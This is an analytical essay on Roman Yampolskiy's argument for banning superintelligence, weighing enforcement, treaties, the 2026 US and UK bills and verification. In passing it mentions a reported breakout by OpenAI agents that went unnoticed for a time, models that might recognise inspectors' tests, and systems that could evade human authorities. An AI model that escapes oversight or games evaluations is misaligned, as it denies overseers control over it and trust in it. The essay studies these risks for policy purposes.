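A pause that ends when someone produces a proof will never end if no such proof can exist. Yampolskiy accepted this when he told Fridman that the pause would become a permanent ban if he was right about control. If Fridman was right, he said, development could go ahead once the safety tools were ready.

Supporters of the conditional rule therefore don't have to agree about the uncontrollability thesis. Someone who expects researchers to solve the control problem in ten years can support the rule as a ten-year delay, while Yampolskiy can support the same rule and expect it to last forever.

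By September 2026 he had given up this common ground and was calling for a permanent ban. The change affects whether anyone builds superintelligence only if his thesis is false, in which case a permanent ban would keep a safe superintelligence illegal even after someone had shown how to build one. He seemed to recognise that this would be a loss. In the same interview with The Great Simplification, he said it would be "wonderful" if the labs worked out how to control their systems, and that this "would solve the whole problem".

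A conditional prohibition fits Yampolskiy's evidence better than a permanent one, because he has not proved that control is impossible. There may be a practical case for a permanent prohibition, since companies that expected it to end would have a reason to keep their teams and hardware ready and to press for a loose interpretation of the condition for ending it. That argument is about incentives and does not depend on whether control is possible.

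The 2025 statement also has a condition, but different evidence would meet it. Scientists can reach a broad consensus that something is safe, as they have with aircraft, without proving that it will never fail. Yampolskiy wants a guarantee that holds indefinitely, so a mechanism with a very small remaining risk might satisfy the scientists and still fail his test.

In practice, Yampolskiy's test would also require a scientific consensus, but about a much stronger claim. He told Fridman that mathematicians accept a proof through something like a democratic vote, and that some proofs are now so long that experts need years to judge them. A proof that superintelligence is controllable would probably be at least as hard to check, and people would have to agree that it was correct before anyone could rely on it.

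The statement is stricter than his 2024 condition in one respect, because it also requires public support. Under his condition, a valid proof would be enough to restart development, even if most people still objected to being replaced at work or to living alongside a superior intelligence. The institute did not define "strong public buy-in". In its own poll in the United States, 64 percent of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. The 64 percent endorsed a conditional delay, so the figure is not evidence of majority support for Yampolskiy's permanent ban.

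### Whether narrow AI gives most of the benefits

Yampolskiy argues that people would lose little from a ban because they can get most of what they want from narrow AI. He gave UofL News the examples of developing a drug and driving a car. He told Fridman that relying on narrow AI resembles the way constitutions divide power between a legislature, an executive and courts so that nobody holds all of it. By September 2026 he was making a bolder claim, telling The Great Simplification that narrow systems, each superhuman at its own task, could provide "all the economic and knowledge benefits".

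His favourite example is protein folding, which means working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. It suits his case unusually well because the task has a clear input and output, biologists had already solved many structures that a model could learn from, and experiments can check the answers. He also expects narrow AI to cure ageing, but nobody has a collection of successful cures to train a model on, and researchers have to combine findings from many fields and decide which ideas deserve an experiment. Narrow tools could help with many of these steps, but people would still have to connect them. Yampolskiy accepts this, since he wants a human to use each tool. One drawback of relying on narrow AI is therefore delay, which could be serious for patients who are already ill.

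A general-purpose model that did specialist science well would be a harder case for Yampolskiy. If such a model designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, and specialised biology models helped choose the best candidates, that would weaken the idea that protein work belongs to narrow AI. It would not show that general models can do this work without narrow ones.

Yampolskiy comes closest to answering such a case in an undated interview, Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, where he conceded that the boundary of narrow AI gets "fuzzy" with large neural networks. He said that a sufficiently advanced narrow system might drift towards general abilities, or that somebody might quickly repurpose it. He still considered narrow AI a much better path than training a model on all the data in the world, because a system trained only on chess is very unlikely to be capable of synthetic biology.

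Judging from his other statements, Yampolskiy would probably add that the specialised models' contribution showed how much science can gain without a general system. That reply would be only partly convincing, because only a direct comparison could show whether the specialised models would have done as well alone.

Such a case also would not show that science needs superintelligence. A model can be general without being superior to all humans in every domain, and Yampolskiy told Digital Disruption that exceptional people could still beat the AI systems of the time in specific fields. A prohibition limited to superintelligence in his sense would not cover such a model.

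However, the rule he described to The Great Simplification would reach much further. He wanted developers to train each model for one specific problem instead of training on all available data and trying to make models as capable as possible. Under that rule, companies could not train new general-purpose models like those people use every day, even if the models were far from the superintelligence he wants to ban. He had already told Fridman that GPT-4 was "well beyond narrow AI".

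He sets the limit this early because developers don't know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. In an example he gave Fridman, a model starts a nine-month training run at about human level and becomes superintelligent after two months, but its developers don't begin testing it until the end. In that case, a rule that applied only to finished superintelligence would take effect too late.

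But this means the ban would give up more than he suggests. It would forgo whatever future general models would have contributed to medicine, science and ordinary work, and he offers no estimate of that to support his claim that narrow AI could provide most of the benefits. On Digital Disruption he relied instead on the size of the stakes, saying that people who already have hundreds of billions have no reason to gamble everything for another 1 percent of wealth. If the risk of extinction is anywhere near as high as he believes, the ban would be worthwhile even if narrow AI provided only half of the benefits. The claim about narrow AI matters most for persuading people who think the risk is much lower, and they have the most reason to ask for evidence.

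## Whether a ban on superintelligence could be enforced

To enforce a ban on superintelligence, lawmakers would have to define a system that nobody has built yet. Inspectors would have to detect attempts to build one, and companies and governments would have to trust that their rivals had stopped too. Yampolskiy's answers to these problems have changed along with his views on safety.

### The treaty proposals of 2017

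In 2017, Yampolskiy and Anand Ramamoorthy, then at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote a paper on how to avoid an arms race for AGI. In *Beyond MAD?*, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) doubted that mutually assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other, would keep the peace between states with AGI. A state with AGI would have many more ways to attack, such as wrecking a rival's economy or disabling its power grid. Companies and rogue individuals might also join the race, and individuals would be harder to monitor.

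Their first proposal, modeled on the International Space Station, was for countries to build the world's only AGI together under a new United Nations agency. All UN members would ratify a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" that shared the risks and benefits equally, so no country would have a reason to race.

They admitted that the world was not ready for this and also proposed a watchdog with jurisdiction in every country. It would track government and corporate programmes and could freeze or terminate any that broke the treaty. They suggested studying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. But they thought countries were less likely to create the watchdog than the joint project, because uniting people to build something is perhaps easier than setting up a body that tells everyone else what not to do. They also mentioned a "Nanny AI" that would delay AGI programmes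 around the world, and warned that it would bring its own risks.

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy did not propose a ban. They expected somebody to build AGI eventually, and they cited an argument that outright bans can backfire by making forbidden research more attractive. They concluded that an AI arms race "most likely cannot be stopped, only managed." If superintelligence cannot be controlled, a joint project offers no protection once its AGI becomes superintelligent. That leaves the watchdog, which they had considered harder to create than the joint project.

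Inspections could also make a race more dangerous. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy cited a game-theoretic model in which the danger grew when competing teams knew more about each other's work. They thought this would apply only if nations were seeking dominance, but those are the nations a watchdog would most need to inspect. An inspection might reassure a government that its rival has stopped or reveal that the rival is ahead.

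### Doubts about law and an appeal to self-interest

In 2024, Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he did not expect people to heed his warning. A pause in one country leaves other countries free to continue. Training the most advanced models then took money and staff on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but he said that if a desktop computer could do it five years later, "regulation will not help." He described much of the regulation of large training runs as "security theater" because the terms are vague, nobody can meaningfully monitor a training run, and tests cannot reveal everything a model can do. He still strongly supported such rules because they slow developers down.

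Falling training costs make a permanent ban particularly hard to enforce. Suppose that training a dangerous system costs $1 billion and that the cost halves every year. After ten years it would be about $1 million, and inspectors who began with a handful of companies would have to watch thousands of organisations. Governments could slow the decline in costs by restricting chip production and research into more efficient training, but those limits would affect far more than superintelligence.

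Yampolskiy puts more hope in developers' interest in their own survival. He told Fridman that the people who run AI companies, many of them young and rich, would lose their families and friends along with everyone else. He said that people who did terrible things in the past at least got into the history books, but this time there might be no history. In September 2026 he also argued on The Great Simplification that leaders who want to keep power should not build superintelligence, because neither the Chinese Communist Party nor President Trump would be in charge afterwards.

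Yampolskiy told Fridman that self-interest has not stopped the labs so far because they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by acting selfishly although all would do better by cooperating. A company that is only 1 percent better than its competitor captures more of the profits, so the risk is worth taking for the company even if society loses. He told The Great Simplification that a lab that stops alone gets replaced while the others carry on. He therefore wants the United States and China to press all the leading labs to stop at the same time.

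### How a race becomes a shared danger

When Konstantin Kisin, a host of Triggernometry, said that China would build superintelligence if the West did not, Yampolskiy called this "the dumbest argument ever" and compared it to killing all your friends because somebody else might do it first. He argued that it doesn't matter who builds an uncontrolled superintelligence, because the outcome is the same.

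The table shows how this claim changes the choice facing two countries, A and B. The numbers are illustrative, and higher ones are better for A.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's result if a builder keeps control | A's result if nobody can keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 3 | 3 |
| Build | Stop | 4 | 0 |
| Stop | Build | 1 | 0 |
| Build | Build | 2 | 0 |

If a builder can keep control of superintelligence, A does better by building it whether or not B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B stops, and 2 instead of 1 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped. If nobody can keep control, breaking an agreement to stop would lower A's payoff from 3 to 0, so A has no reason to cheat.

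Leaders do not know whether control is possible. Suppose A's leaders think a builder has a probability *p* of keeping control. If B stops, the expected value to A is 4*p* from building and 3 from stopping, so A should stop whenever *p* is below 75 percent. Yampolskiy therefore doesn't have to convince leaders that control is impossible, because with these values a leader who thought the chance of keeping control was 50 percent would still prefer to stop. But the threshold depends on how much a leader values winning. If building alone were worth 10 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to 30 percent.

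But if B builds, A can expect 2*p* from building and only *p* from stopping, so A should build too unless control is impossible. Two countries that both fear superintelligence may therefore still race if neither trusts the other to stop, so an agreement needs verification.

The argument also fails if leaders are confident that they could control what they build. Yampolskiy himself wrote in the 2017 paper that AGI could give a state an incalculable advantage. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The US administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so he may have meant AI in general rather than a system superior to all humans.

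Yampolskiy is more optimistic about China. He told Triggernometry that the Chinese had expressed great concern about safety and would hold back if the United States signalled that it was not entering an arms race. When Kisin questioned this, Yampolskiy said, "I suspect they would," and added that China's politicians understand the danger better because they are scientists and engineers, whereas American politicians are lawyers. He also said that Chinese scientists discuss the risks with American colleagues, which he thinks they could not do without their government's approval. The politicians' technical understanding and the scientists' willingness to talk are weak evidence that China would stop.

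Kisin also argued that AI could be a powerful weapon before it became superintelligent. Yampolskiy conceded that a country with smarter drones would dominate a battlefield, but called this a very short-term advantage. Even a short-term advantage is a serious problem for a ban, because a country could build almost to the limit and stop there, an option the table leaves out. Each country would want to be the last to stop, and neither would know exactly where the limit was.

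### The American and British bills

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent US ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in the development of advanced AI. An early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word "match" would have extended the ban to AGI. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the later bill covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability, as well as those able to destroy or disempower humanity.

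The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

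In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would ban AI that can seriously damage the country's security because it can overpower or get around the human authorities. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that may differ in detail from the version Sobel introduced, lists those authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Because this definition is based on power rather than intelligence, it might also cover a narrow system capable of devastating cyberattacks.

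Under the draft, individuals could receive life sentences. Companies could face fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. After a conviction, the court would normally order the models involved to be destroyed.

Yampolskiy is not known to have endorsed either bill. He gave his September interview to The Great Simplification before Sanders and Sobel introduced them. Like him, Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. But they would let companies develop advanced systems with approval, while he wants developers to stop training general-purpose models.

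Neither bill was likely to pass when it appeared. Out-Law noted that bills from individual British MPs very rarely become law, and Cappelletti reported before the midterm elections that the American bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, covering only recursive self-improvement, that might attract Republican support.

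### Whether the American bill would ban existing systems

Casar pointed to the September bill when an interviewer asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work. Del Schlangen objected in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill uses the term only once and does not define it. The bill instead lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence, and it would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Sanders and Casar had said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen argued that, by Sanders and Casar's own description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading labs are developing now. He added that people could face criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations.

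This is a strong objection to the wording. Roll Call lists the ability to deceive humans as another precursor, and if the bill doesn't limit this further, it could cover a program that bluffs at poker. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the proposed department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so companies might be able to modify their models instead of abandoning them. But to obey the law, a company would need to know which capabilities to remove and how completely.

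Supporters of a ban have a good reason to restrict precursors, since a law limited to finished superintelligence would come too late. The restrictions still need to be clear, and ControlAI's draft shows how lawmakers could make them more precise. The draft would ban automated AI research only where the AI shapes the goals or methods and no person has approved them before each main stage. Engineers could still use AI to write code under their direction.

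ControlAI's draft also treats dangerous skills differently than the American bill does. It targets work that produces a "material improvement" in skills such as hacking and manipulation, so a company would not break the law simply by owning a model that already had them. But training a general-purpose model often improves many skills at once, so companies might have to stop developing such models even if none was close to superintelligence.

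The argument that a ban would sacrifice AI's benefits is stronger against broader bans. Daniel Castro (2026), president of the technology think tank ITIF, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Supporters can reply that narrow AI would still provide many of those benefits, but this reply defends a ban limited to superintelligence better than one that also covers many general-purpose models.

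### How inspectors could detect a violation

ControlAI's draft has the more detailed plan for detection, which begins with computing power. Designated suppliers would have to record who uses their AI hardware, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose. They would also have to report suspected violations. This should work best while dangerous training runs need huge data centres, but Yampolskiy thinks they may eventually fit on a desktop.

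Inspectors could also test a company's models on its premises. They could forbid the company to watch the tests or keep a record of them, which would make it harder for developers to train a model to pass. But this secrecy would not help if, as Yampolskiy fears, the model itself recognised the test.

A company may also fail to notice what its own systems are doing. Yampolskiy said people took months to notice the breakout by OpenAI's agents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes what appears to be the same incident and puts the delay at nearly two weeks. Even two weeks would be a long time if the system were improving itself. The draft includes legal protection for whistleblowers and companies that report accidents, but these protections help only after someone notices the problem.

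These powers would give inspectors much more information than Yampolskiy assumed in 2024, when he said nobody could meaningfully monitor training runs. They could make a large secret project in Britain difficult and risky, but inspectors might still miss one, and by the standard Yampolskiy applies to AI safety, a single undetected project could be fatal.

### Foreign rivals

A national law can solve part of the prisoner's dilemma among companies. If every American lab has to stop, none of them loses business to another American lab by obeying. Yampolskiy told Triggernometry that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said publicly that he would be willing to pause if others slowed down. A law could assure each American lab that the others would stop too, which voluntary promises don't do.

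A compulsory American pause would not stop a foreign lab. Roll Call reported that Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose such a pause without an international agreement. In the table, a country that stops alone gets 1 if its rival can control superintelligence and 0 if nobody can. In both cases, it has given up its own programme without preventing its rival from building superintelligence.

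Sanders told Cappelletti in reply that Ronald Reagan, an arch-conservative, had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the communist Mikhail Gorbachev, and "I think we can do that again now." That treaty shows that rivals can make agreements when both fear the result of a race. However, inspectors would find it harder to identify a forbidden training run than to count missiles, because the run may look like ordinary work in a data centre. An AI treaty would need inspectors who could check what the computers were doing without exposing military or commercial secrets.

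Sanders and Casar also want export controls to stop other countries from developing superintelligence. Controls on advanced chips could make an American pause less risky by slowing competitors, but they would not constrain a country that made its own chips. They might also convince China that the United States wanted to preserve its lead, which would make the signal Yampolskiy hopes for less believable.

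ControlAI's draft would not apply to work done entirely outside the United Kingdom, but it would require the government to seek a worldwide ban with inspections and to hold ministerial meetings on the subject twice a year. In January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath had already asked the government about plans for an international moratorium, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of parliamentary debates.

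Some supporters argue for a ban on security grounds. In a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, a former defence secretary compared the scale of the threat from superintelligence to that of nuclear war. Sobel told Parliament that superintelligence in British data centres would be like a "rogue power" under nobody's command. These arguments are strong if superintelligence probably cannot be controlled, but they will not persuade a government that expects to control it and fears that its rival will do so first.

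Some people who have not endorsed the American bill still support verification. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, preferred a "more measured approach" but wanted an enforceable and verifiable agreement between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Representative Ro Khanna called for basic inspections and safety standards with China. Such an agreement would leave superintelligence legal but let the two countries practise the inspections that a ban would need.

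### Resilience as an alternative

Other critics would put more effort into preparing for harm from AI. In November 2026, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan called societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand damage and recover from it, for example through stronger computer networks and better plans for disease outbreaks. A country can take such measures without knowing at what point AI becomes superintelligent or what its rivals are building, and they also help against accidents and criminals.

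The obvious reply is Yampolskiy's argument that humanity gets no second chance. If superintelligence is as dangerous as he believes, that is a good reason not to treat resilience as a substitute for prevention. Resilience is still worth pursuing alongside a ban, because even a well-enforced ban could miss a violation, and better defences might contain a dangerous system well short of superintelligence.
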